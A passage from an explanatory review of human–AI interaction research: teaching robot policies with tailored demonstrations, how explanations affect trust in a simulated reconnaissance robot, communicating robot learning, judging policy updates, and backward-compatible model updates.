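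Of the 70 people who started in the full-cycle group, 69 made at least one mistake in the tests during the teaching, so hardly anyone learned both tasks from the planned demonstrations alone. The researchers excluded the one participant who passed every test, because that person never saw the extra help.

Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than from examples that suited each person. The full-cycle group practised predicting routes throughout the lessons, whereas people who saw only demonstrations did not have to predict any until the final test. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial with 30 students. Everyone answered quizzes about a robot whose behaviour had changed, but the system used the answers to choose examples for only half of them. That half scored higher on average at predicting actions and ranking the robot's goals. The trial had only 15 people in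 each group, so it is encouraging but limited evidence that personalised examples help.

Their system was less successful at identifying what people believed. In a separate test, Qian and colleagues told 33 people what a robot was trying to do, quizzed them and checked whether the software could identify the policy described to them. It identified the exact policy for 12 people in a rescue task and only two in a navigation task, though it often chose a very similar one. Participants' answers matched the description only three-quarters of the time in the rescue task and half the time in the navigation task. Some had probably formed a different belief from the one described, so the researchers had no reliable correct answer to compare with the system's estimate.

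### Choosing examples in the right order

Showing the most surprising example first isn't always best. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 216 people fixed demonstrations, chosen either to challenge their likely beliefs or by the older method of one-action departures. People who saw the challenging demonstrations predicted more routes correctly on difficult test maps (44% against 37%) but fewer on easy ones (83% against 90%). The later paper suggests that the lessons moved on too quickly from the early ideas, which was one reason for adding tests.

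The loss on easy maps came from one version of the lessons. When challenging demonstrations covered all the features from the start, people got 75% of the easy routes right. When the demonstrations introduced the features gradually, people got 91% right, about the same as with the older method. Introducing features gradually may therefore prevent some of the confusion that the tests later have to correct.

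Researchers can treat the choice of order as a sequential decision problem, much like the robot's own. The situation is what the user currently believes, the available actions are the examples, and the reward is how much her understanding improves. An example that teaches little by itself may be worthwhile if it prepares her for the next one. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein develop a version of this idea using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns probabilities to the possible rewards. Their method scores each step of a demonstration:

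score = probability of the action under the true rewards ÷ its average probability under the user's possible beliefs

If the robot has a 90% chance of crossing the mud and the user's beliefs imply a 30% chance, showing the crossing scores 3. An action she already expects 90% of the time scores 1. The software then looks for the sequence of steps with the highest total score, giving later steps less weight. Choudhury and colleagues report that simulated users inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from baseline ones, but they had not yet tested the method with people.

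Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, did test a simpler approach with people, though for an image classifier and not an agent. The 488 participants completed some or all of a series of rounds in which they saw an explanation and then predicted how the classifier would label handwritten Japanese characters. The software chose each explanation to cover the kind of case, such as false positives, that the person had predicted worst in the previous round. Average prediction scores were higher than with randomly chosen explanations when the explanations were typical examples or a mixture of examples and saliency maps, but there was little difference with saliency maps alone. Scores varied widely between people, so the advantage is uncertain. The software also chose explanations only for their effect on the next round (γ = 0 in the formula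 for an agent's return), so the experiments didn't test whether planning several explanations ahead would help.

### Do people infer rewards?

All the delivery robot's teaching depends on the assumption that the user works out rewards from behaviour. The 2022 experiment gives this some support. Lee and colleagues predicted that a map would be harder if few of the beliefs a user might hold would produce the right route. People answered correctly on 86% of the maps predicted to be easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. But the maps predicted to be hard may also be more complicated, which would make them difficult however people reason.

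*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely people's inferences match a computer's. Participants watched examples of a simulated self-driving car, then chose which of four paths it would take in each of six new situations. A perfect learner would have needed only one example, because no other set of rewards the researchers considered would have produced exactly that path. People can't detect such small differences between paths, so the researchers designed five models of an imperfect learner and used each to choose examples. They analysed results from 161 people.

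The most successful model assumed that people reject a possible set of rewards only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Its examples led to significantly better answers than the single example chosen for a perfect learner (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison because it had done best of the five, which makes a lucky result more likely. Most of the others did little better than the perfect-learner model, and even the best model's examples did not significantly outperform examples from randomly chosen situations.

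Models based on differences in reward did worst on average, although the difference between types of model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This matters for the delivery robot because its particle filter also uses differences in reward to evaluate beliefs. A user may care more about whether two routes look alike than whether they have nearly the same reward.

Huang and colleagues also found that people who had seen the car merge behind another vehicle, but never in front of one, tended to assume that it always merged behind. In situations where it would merge in front, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples of every type of manoeuvre to those from their best model, people did better than with random examples, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Huang and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement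 learning alone doesn't capture how people generalise from examples.

People may instead look for the most similar example and copy it. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared reward inference with this simpler strategy, called imitation learning. They showed 147 people a summary of an agent's behaviour, asked them to predict its actions in new situations, and then asked how they had decided. One of the two agents chose treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six measurements, which participants saw as bar charts with the medical names disguised. The other moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

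In the medical task, 78% of participants described matching new patients to similar ones, and only one described anything like reward inference. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time with summaries designed for imitation and 33% of the time with summaries designed for reward inference; guessing would give 25%. In the grid task, 27% described inferring the agent's goals, 15% described imitation, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring goals got 66% right, and those who described imitation got 27%. But the type of summary made no difference, even for people who said they had inferred goals.

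The delivery task is more like the grid, so the assumption is more plausible there than it would be for medical treatment, but it could still cause problems with some users. Suppose a user has learned "go round mud" by copying the first demonstration, so she predicts a detour on every map, even one where the detour would take four actions. The particle filter treats this as evidence that she thinks mud carries a large penalty, when she hasn't thought about penalties at all. The extra demonstration then shows the robot crossing mud, and she may just copy that instead.

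Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), looks more directly at how people reason in these tasks. In it, 39 people learned the delivery and skateboard tasks from fixed lessons taken from Lee and colleagues' work, and 25 of them had to explain their answers in writing during the lessons. Of those 25, fifteen mostly referred to the costs and benefits of different features, and two mostly referred to copying earlier examples. The others tended to restate the task or say how confident they were. The fifteen who reasoned about costs and benefits generally predicted routes better than those in the other main categories. Narayan takes this as support for the reward-inference model, but the other ten reasoned in some other way or didn't reveal how they reasoned. Asking for explanations may also have encouraged people to think about costs.

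The thesis mainly tested whether people learn more from mistakes. During the lessons, one group predicted routes as usual and another also explained their predictions. A third saw a wrong route, explained the error and then corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common errors in the earlier study, such as driving through mud when a two-action detour was available. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, regret or how demanding they found the lessons.

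Narayan also tested the 30 people who returned a day or so later, whereas Lee and colleagues had tested people only straight after the lessons. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly and the group that didn't got slightly worse. Narayan presents this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were far from significant, with only 8 to 12 people left in each group. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

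## A reconnaissance robot that reports what it has learned

The delivery robot's policy stayed the same throughout the lessons, so what users learned about it remained true. When a robot keeps learning, a user's once-accurate understanding of it may become outdated within days. Researchers at the University of Southern California studied this problem with a simulated robot that scouts buildings ahead of a person. In early versions the robot only explained its advice, and in a later one it also reported what it had learned from its mistakes.

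### Advice from uncertain beliefs

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, had people search a foreign town with a robot, eight buildings per mission. The robot enters each building first, carrying a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. The robot then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to wear protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off takes about a minute. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team has to search the whole town again.

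The robot chooses its advice by solving a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a standard model for planning when an agent can't observe everything that matters. It can't be certain whether gunmen are inside, so it calculates the probability that they are, called its belief, from its sensor readings and its assumptions about how reliable each sensor is. It then gives the advice with the highest expected reward, which depends on the person's health and the time the search takes.

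Suppose that gunmen are as likely as not to be in a building. The robot's model assumes that the camera misses 10% of gunmen and never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without, and friendly talk in the rest. If the camera detects nobody and the talk is friendly, the probability that the building is safe is

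(1 × 0.8) ÷ (1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 98%

If the talk is suspicious, it is

(1 × 0.2) ÷ (1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 71%

Now suppose the camera is broken and misses every gunman. The robot may declare the building safe in both cases, depending on how its rewards are weighted, but its lower confidence in the second case is a warning.

The software produces explanations by inserting quantities from this calculation into prepared sentences. It can report the robot's confidence, the chance of injury, the sensor readings, the assumed reliability of a sensor, or the expected costs and benefits of the advice. These explanations are faithful in that the robot used the same quantities to choose its advice. They also repeat any mistake in its model, such as an assumption that a broken camera is reliable.

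### Why two sensors were not enough

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online and analysed data from 202. Each person completed three missions with one of eight versions of the robot. Four versions were always right. The other four had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when gunmen were inside. The group's papers differ on how accurate these faulty versions were, with figures of 80% and about 83%. In each set of four, one version gave no explanation, one reported readings from the weapons sensor and camera, one reported readings from all three sensors, and one stated its confidence as a percentage.

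Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. The results for the robot with the faulty camera were very different:

| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Advice followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
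| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The two-sensor explanation failed because it didn't tell people what to do. Someone who has worked out that the camera is broken still doesn't know whether there are gunmen inside. The microphone provides separate evidence, so if the camera detects nobody but the microphone picks up a hostile conversation, the person can suspect the camera and knows to wear the gear. A confidence percentage helps the person decide whether to wear the gear but doesn't help them find the fault.

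The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers added the three-sensor and confidence versions after the two-sensor one failed, and recruited new participants for them. They also removed a sentence about the protective gear, which made the new messages shorter. All 18 people excluded for incomplete data had received explanations, so the remaining participants in those groups may have been more diligent. These problems seem unlikely to account for a difference as large as 94% against 43%.

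### Following more and judging better

The share of advice that people followed did not differ significantly between the four explanations, although their decisions clearly improved. We can estimate what changed by subtracting the advice followed from the correct decisions. Both figures include the right advice that people followed, so the difference is the wrong advice they rejected minus the wrong advice they followed. If a fifth of the advice was wrong, people without explanations followed about 56% of the wrong advice and rejected 21% of the right advice. With confidence percentages, they followed about 32% of the wrong advice and rejected 2% of the right advice. These estimates from group averages suggest that both over-reliance and under-reliance fell. The two changes partly cancel out in the overall rate of compliance.

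*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill covering six of the eight versions, reports a correlation of 0.96 between following the robot and deciding correctly. Part of this correlation is built in, because following a robot that is always right means deciding correctly. Following the robot had almost no correlation with mission success (0.05), perhaps because one wrong "safe" assessment can make a whole search fail.

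Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My looks?*, repeated the comparison with 61 military cadets. Each cadet worked with eight versions of a robot that assessed 12 of every 15 buildings correctly. Without explanations, the cadets followed 89% of the advice and made the correct decision 69% of the time. With confidence percentages, they followed 79% and were correct 85% of the time. By the same subtraction, they followed practically all the wrong advice without explanations and about a third of it with confidence percentages.

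The rise in correct decisions is stronger evidence of better calibration than the 79%, which Wang and colleagues cite as a sign of it because it is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. Someone who followed a random 80% of the advice would also match that figure, but would be correct only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

A confidence percentage can produce this improvement because it lets people weigh the risk themselves. In the 2018 version, wearing the gear added 40 seconds and an injury added three minutes, so the gear saved time on average when the chance of danger was above 40/180, or 22%. If the robot's percentages were accurate, a person should have worn the gear whenever the robot's confidence that a building was safe was below 78%. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that people might learn such a rule, with a threshold of perhaps 75%.

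The cadets also had to name the faulty parts of the robot. They succeeded 41% of the time without explanations but 28% with confidence percentages, even though they rated their understanding higher with the percentages (3.7 against 2.8 out of 7). This may be because cadets who had a useful number had less need to investigate the sensors. A confidence percentage would help someone who only has to get through the town, but an engineer who has to repair the robot would be better off with the sensor readings.

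Some versions of the robot acknowledged each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant effect on any measure. The researchers introduced each mission's robot as a new one, so the cadets never saw whether a robot kept its promise.

### Turning updates into messages

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) tested a robot that learned during the mission and could describe its updates. It used model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from results what advice to give for each set of readings, without a model of how the buildings or sensors worked.

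A simple version of this kind of learning uses the rule

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose the sensors detect no chemicals and no gunmen, but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. The robot values the advice "safe" at 2 and "dangerous" at 1, so it says the building is safe. The person goes in without gear and is killed, a result worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.05, the value of "safe" falls to 2 + 0.05 × (−10 − 2) = 1.4. The robot has learned from the death but would still give the same advice, because 1.4 is greater than 1. After a second death in the same circumstances, the value falls to 0.83, which is below 1, so the advice changes to "dangerous".

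People would find a table of such values hard to read, so the software turns the current policy into a decision tree. In this example, the tree first checks whether the sensors have detected chemicals and then whether the camera has detected a gunman. If neither has, the result is "safe". After the second death, the tree has an extra check for suspicious talk.

The robot explained its advice using the path it had taken through the tree. If it had detected chemicals, it cited them and left out the other sensors. It explained its learning by describing what had changed in the tree since the last policy update. In one sample message, it says that its estimate of a building was wrong and that it has updated its model, but would give the same recommendation for the same readings. The model can change without changing the recommendation, as happens after the first death in the example. This message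 is more specific than the promise the cadets received, because someone can check it the next time those readings occur.

### What the reports of learning changed

Participants searched 45 buildings in a single mission. One group received only the robot's recommendations, another also received explanations of its decisions, and a third received explanations of both its decisions and its learning. According to the summary in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), the third group followed the advice significantly more often than either of the others and made significantly more correct choices. The increase in compliance seemed to come from people following advice not to wear the gear.

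The researchers scripted the sensor readings, so the robot made the same mistakes in the same order for everyone. This is a strength, because differences between the groups must come from the messages. But no group received reports of learning without explanations of decisions, so the reports might have worked less well alone. The third group also had more to read, and the robot admitted its mistakes to them, either of which might have affected their behaviour.

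It is less clear that the third group was better at telling good advice from bad. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that the robot made only five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless. Someone who followed every recommendation would have made 40 correct choices out of 45. Participants averaged 29.4, so their main problem was rejecting good advice.

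Under these conditions, almost anything that makes people more compliant will also make them more correct. Someone who follows 60% of the advice at random will make about 26 correct choices (24 from following right advice and 2 from rejecting wrong advice). Someone who follows 80% will make about 33, without understanding the robot any better. It would be better evidence to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, although the robot's five mistakes give each person few chances to show good judgement.

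The reports of learning seem to have made people more willing to accept the robot's judgment that a building is safe, which is the most dangerous kind of advice when it is wrong. A person who follows a mistaken "safe" dies, while one who wears the gear in a building correctly declared safe loses only a little time, although the study counts that choice as wrong.

The explanations had a fairly small effect on compliance. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors*, a study of 148 participants, differences between the three groups accounted for only 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot after the first building, and this effect fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Individual behaviour was a better predictor. People who followed the advice immediately after the robot's first mistake, at the sixth building, went on to follow it about 19 percentage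 points more often than people who didn't. With that choice added, the statistical model explained 22% of the variation in later compliance. A questionnaire about people's general disposition to trust others predicted compliance less well, and those who scored higher followed the robot slightly less.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that a robot could use such early choices to adapt its communication to each person. This would give it a simple user model without a long questionnaire. The model would predict that someone is likely to reject the next recommendation, but it would not identify the reason. She may distrust the camera, be cautious or have misunderstood the task, and each of these calls for a different explanation.

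The two 2023 papers also do not report whether the robot's statements about its learning were accurate. Researchers could check this by running the policy and the tree on every combination of sensor readings and comparing their advice. If each of the three sensors gave a yes-or-no reading, there would be only eight combinations. Researchers could also find the next building with the same readings and see whether the robot gave the advice it had said it would, or ask participants to predict that advice, as Qian and colleagues did in 2024 with quizzes about a robot whose behaviour had changed. Without such tests, it remains possible that a vague but reassuring message might have raised compliance just as much.

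### Rating the robot by one's own results

After the missions, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney and colleagues examined whether these ratings depended on how well people's own choices had turned out, adjusting for the version of the robot and how often each person had followed its advice. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the 2016 study, and 0.10 points higher in the learning study.

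Ten more correct choices in the learning study would therefore raise the rating by about one point. If two people followed the same number of recommendations but differed by ten correct choices, one must have followed all five of the robot's mistakes and the other none. Both would have discovered the mistakes on entering the buildings, so they had much the same evidence about the robot, but only the person who followed the mistakes had suffered the consequences.

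Gurney and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by someone's character when circumstances mattered more. Their data can't confirm that explanation. People who had worked out when to ignore the robot might have rated it higher because they understood it better, not because they were pleased with their results. The pattern was also less consistent for the other two traits. Correct choices predicted integrity ratings only in the 2016 study, and the evidence on ability was weak in both studies.

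The learning study's ratings are also a poor guide to the robot because the type of explanation accounted for 15% of the variation in ratings of its ability, although its ability was the same in all three groups. If the greenhouse grower rates her robot after a good harvest, her rating may partly reflect the harvest and the way the robot talks.

### Screens, headsets and wristbands

The reconnaissance robot reported what it had learned as text on a screen, which is only one of the options. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explicit messages like these from implicit communication, in which people infer what a robot has learned by watching or correcting it. For example, someone who guides a robot arm by hand can feel it resist and conclude that it hasn't yet learned the task.

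The timing of updates affects what people can infer. Habibian and colleagues point out that when a robot learns from many corrections at once, its teacher may not know which of them changed its behaviour. The greenhouse robot has this problem because it retrains overnight on a whole day's corrections. A morning message could help by linking each change to the correction that caused it, if the software can trace this.

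A flat screen can hide depth errors in a robot's movements. Augmented reality, which overlays images on the user's view of the real world, can show a learned path where the robot will actually follow it. In an experiment by Diehl and colleagues that the review describes, people recognised faulty movements no better in augmented reality than on a screen, but they preferred augmented reality and found it more natural. Liu and colleagues let people edit the robot's learned decision tree in augmented reality. With a similar tool, a member of the reconnaissance team could add the question about suspicious talk without waiting for a second death.

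Touch can attract attention when the user is looking elsewhere. Mullen and colleagues combined augmented reality, which showed what a robot arm had learned, with a wristband that vibrated when the robot was unsure what to do next. Teams performed better with both devices than with either alone. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues wrapped a robot's joints in inflatable displays, each of which inflated when the robot was unsure how to move that joint. Such signals can show where a robot needs help, but they can't express a rule like "the same readings will get the same advice", so the robot still needs text or speech to report one.

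More recent research also finds that explanations can make people more compliant. In *Let people fail! Exploring the influence of explainable virtual and robotic agents* (2024), participants relied more on a humanoid robot's suggestions when it justified them with adaptive explanations than with standard ones. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tests whether people can judge if an update has improved an agent, and finds that they tend to assume their feedback has helped. A message that the robot has "updated its model" could easily strengthen that assumption.

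## Judging whether an update made an agent better

Users who are notified that an agent has updated its model still don't know whether the update is an improvement. Without a notice, they may miss the update altogether. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had people look for matches to historical photographs while the software switched, without notice, between face-recognition models from 2017 and 2021. They also ran a two-week diary study in which ten regular users of a website for identifying people in Civil War photographs could choose between the two models. They found that people had trouble noticing updates and formed conflicting theories about them.

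A user who knows about an update still has to compare two policies after seeing only a few moments of each. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (October 2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested which moments help most.

### Correcting an agent and checking the result

Their agent moved around a small grid collecting coloured balls. A blue ball was worth 4 points and a green one 2. A red ball cost 2 points, stepping in lava cost 3, and every step cost 0.1, so a short cut through one lava tile paid off only if it saved more than 30 steps. Participants learned these scores, took a quiz and played three practice games. They then trained the agent over five rounds:

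1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. She went back through its moves and entered a better one wherever she disagreed.
3. The software searched a set of ready-made policies for the one that agreed with most of her corrections so far.
4. It showed her the old and new policies side by side, and she chose which to keep.

An update could make the agent worse because the corrections covered only situations the participant had seen. For example, a participant might correct the agent for ignoring green balls on a board with little lava. The policy that best matches her corrections may also be bad at avoiding lava, which will only show on a board with more lava. Before each comparison, the researchers warned participants that updates could improve or degrade performance.

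Ideally, the participant would keep the new policy only if V(new) > V(old), where V is the return a policy earns on average, according to what she wants. Solomon and colleagues estimated this by averaging each policy's score over 18 boards. They analysed data from 280 people in four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

- **Notice only (69 people):** a message about the update. The new policy took over automatically, so this group had no choice to make.
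- **Same board (62):** both policies on the board the participant had just corrected.
- **Random board (76):** both policies on one of the 18 boards, picked at random.
- **Contrasting board (73):** both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

The contrasting board resembles HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when an agent's choice matters most, but it looks for differences between two policies instead.

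### Spotting a harmful update

In the notice-only group, the new policy did better on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but did better across the 18 boards in only 65%. At least 9% of the updates therefore helped on the corrected board without helping overall. Testing on the corrected board alone overstates how often updates help, because the software had picked the new policy to match corrections made there.

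When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the same board chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. People who saw the contrasting board chose it 72.7% of the time. For helpful updates, the contrasting board had only a slight advantage in overall judgements.

People were better at judging whether an update had helped on a given board when they were shown that same board. For helpful updates, they were right 89.8% of the time with the same board and 77.7% with the contrasting one. For harmful updates, accuracy did not differ reliably. Such local judgements may be enough for a grower whose robot will only work in one greenhouse with a fixed layout.

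Participants made only one choice per update, and the researchers scored it both ways. Accepting an update that helped on the corrected board but did harm elsewhere was right by one measure and wrong by the other. Some errors in the same-board group may therefore be sensible answers to the narrower question of whether the update helped on the corrected board.

The difference for harmful updates is large but based on fairly few judgements. The percentages and test statistic imply 77 judgements with the contrasting board and 69 with the same board. The test also assumed that these judgements were independent, although one person could contribute several, so the p-value of 0.0002 somewhat overstates the certainty.

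People with the contrasting board also ended up with better agents. Their final policies averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the notice-only group. The comparison with the random-board group is more informative, because the notice-only group's low score may be partly due to being unable to reject bad updates, not just to seeing no demonstration. A better control group would have read the notice and then decided whether to keep the new policy.

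After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final game, with a bonus that depended on the score. More people delegated to the agent in the contrasting-board group than in any other. The difference was significant against the random board (p = 0.02) but not against the same board (p = 0.068) or the notice (p = 0.078), even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. Within the contrasting-board group, people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't, while the other groups showed no such difference. This is better evidence of trust calibration than the delegation rate, because a high rate isn't good in itself.

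Satisfaction ratings would not have identified the most useful display, because they did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, the same board averaged 4.98, the contrasting board 4.90 and the random board 4.61. People rated the same board higher than the contrasting one for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). That rating is reasonable because the same board shows the change most directly, but it doesn't show whether the change was good elsewhere.

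### Choosing the board without a known reward

The software needed the reward function to find the contrasting board. In the experiment, the researchers had written this function and taught it to the participants. Real users seldom supply one, and those who could might not need the demonstration. Software that can score both policies on every board can also average the scores and report which policy is better, or discard a harmful update.

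The method would be more useful if it worked with an incomplete reward function, or with none. Without using scores, software could look for boards where the two policies' actions differ most and let the user judge which behaviour she prefers. But the most visible difference may be unimportant. The search might pick a board where one policy circles a ball clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and miss a board where one policy takes a single step into lava. Solomon and colleagues' results don't show how well this version would work.

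Even with a perfect reward function, the most contrasting board can be misleading. Suppose an update gains half a point on 17 boards and loses 6 points on the eighteenth. The agent is slightly better on average, by (17 × 0.5 − 6) ÷ 18 = 0.14 points, but the user sees only the eighteenth board and will probably reject the update. She might be right to do so if a rare failure is dangerous, as when a robot wrongly declares a building safe. If she cares about the average, she needs to know how typical the example is. Solomon and colleagues sensibly suggest showing the same board as well, so that users can see both the effect of their feedback and its wider consequences, but this would not solve the problem.

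The updates in the experiment were also unusually clear-cut. The software switched between six policies, each fully trained for a different set of preferences, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava. An agent that retrains on a handful of corrections may change unevenly across situations, so that no single board shows the whole difference. For example, the greenhouse robot's new policy might be better with tomatoes, worse with seedlings near the door and otherwise the same.

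### Updates that preserve what users have learned

Designers can also make updates easier for users to adapt to by limiting what changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) take this idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They imagine a doctor who has used a 95% accurate system for a year and learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

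Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, as follows.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72/80 = 0.9. In the other eight cases, a user who has learned to trust the model will now be wrong to do so. A score of 0.9 is no better than we would expect if the new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's, because the new model is right on 90% of all cases. The lowest possible score is 70/80 = 0.875, because the new model makes only ten errors.

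Eight new errors can outweigh a ten-point gain in accuracy. In an experiment described below, Bansal and colleagues paid people 4 cents for accepting a right answer, charged them 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing if they worked out the answer themselves. Over 100 cases, a user who has learned exactly which 20 the old model gets wrong, and does those herself, earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If she does the same after the update, she accepts eight wrong answers and earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, half as much as before, even though the new model is more accurate. Once she has learned the new model's ten errors, she can earn 360 cents.

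To discourage new errors, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to training. A standard classifier learns by reducing a loss, L, which is large when it gives the correct answer a low probability. They replace it with

L_c = L + λD

Here D, the "dissonance", equals L if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the weight the designer gives to compatibility. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, L is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. With λ = 1, the loss stays at 0.92 if the old model was wrong on that case and doubles to 1.83 if it was right, so training gives more weight to the cases users may already rely on. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalising any departure from the old model's probabilities, but this trains the new model to copy the old one's mistakes as well.

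In their experiment with people, players of an assembly-line game decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not learn the task, only when to trust Marvin. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the updated Marvin was wrong only about some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For another group, its errors included objects it had previously got right.

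The compatible update improved the team's results. After the incompatible one, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, until they learned where the new errors were. The errors in the game were unusually easy to learn because they followed a simple rule and players saw the outcome of every decision. A grower may not find out for weeks that the robot gave bad advice about a bed, so she could take much longer to adjust.

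Ordinary training does little to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger data set improved every model, but compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model predicting hospital deaths, whose new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right. This can happen because the researchers measured improvement by how well each model ranked cases from low to high risk, and a ranking can improve while many individual decisions change. With the penalty, they could usually raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but achieving high compatibility reduced performance more.

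A compatible update also leaves some of the user's outdated beliefs in place. In the table, the new model is right on 18 cases that the old one got wrong. These don't lower the compatibility score, but a user who still does those cases herself gains nothing from the improvement. The score counts every new error equally, although an error does the user no harm in a case where she never trusted the model. Bansal and colleagues define a "locally compatible" update, which preserves only the right answers a particular person relies on, but a designer would need a user model to produce one.

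The measure suits classifiers better than agents that plan over time, because it requires a right answer for each case and a robot may have several equally good routes to bed 12. If the robot switches from one route to another, the update is perfectly compatible but may still surprise the grower.

### Why did the answer change?

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts can't generally say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In its example, a doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and the system gives different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because an update that improves a system on average may worsen it in some cases. The same problem can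 arise at a single point in time if a doctor works at two hospitals that have each retrained their copy of the system on local patients.

If the developer has kept the old version of a diagnostic system, software can explain both versions' answers to the same scan and compare the explanations. The reconnaissance robot's learning reports did something similar by describing changes to its decision tree. Hatherley argues that common explanation methods can't help because they describe only the current version, but this conclusion is too strong. It is true of a single saliency map, which may show which part of today's scan led to the diagnosis but not why last month's system would have disagreed. The harder problem is that both versions' explanations may be unfaithful, in which case the difference between them may have little to do with why the answer changed.

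Hatherley calls an explanation that directly compares two actual cases "bi-factual", and regards it as a promising but neglected subject for research. It would answer a question such as "Why did this patient get diagnosis y when the earlier version gave a similar patient diagnosis z?" Another option is an "update card", which lists changes in a system's accuracy, training data and known errors. Cards would be hard to maintain for a system that changes every other day, and general statistics wouldn't settle which diagnosis to believe. Either message also gives a busy doctor more to read. Compatible updates avoid that burden, but developers can't measure compatibility without knowing the right answers. Sepsis, for instance, has no universally agreed definition or test. Hatherley concludes that in high-stakes work, models that people can read directly may often be the best choice for now.

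One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without explaining why. Hatherley replies that we can ask a doctor why they changed their mind, that small updates to a person's knowledge rarely cause dramatic reversals, and that one system may influence millions of decisions. The last point seems the strongest. The first assumes that people can accurately report why their judgement changed.

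The argument is mainly conceptual. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues for the drop in team performance after an update, but the claim that people recover more slowly when they don't understand the reason for the update still needs testing. Participants in the gridworld study never learned why the agent's policy had changed, but those who saw the contrasting board still identified most harmful updates, so seeing what changed may be enough for some decisions.

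### New reasons for the same advice

An update can also change a system's explanations while its advice stays the same. Wang and Yin (2023) isolated this effect in *Watch Out for Updates* by having people make 30 decisions with AI advice and announcing an update halfway through. Everyone received the same recommendations, each with an explanation naming the two features that had contributed most to it. After the update, one group's explanations named the same two features as the old model would have, another's usually named one of them, and a third's almost never named either.

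In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. Some noticed that the explanations had changed, but this had no reliable overall effect on their trust, their satisfaction or how often they followed the advice.

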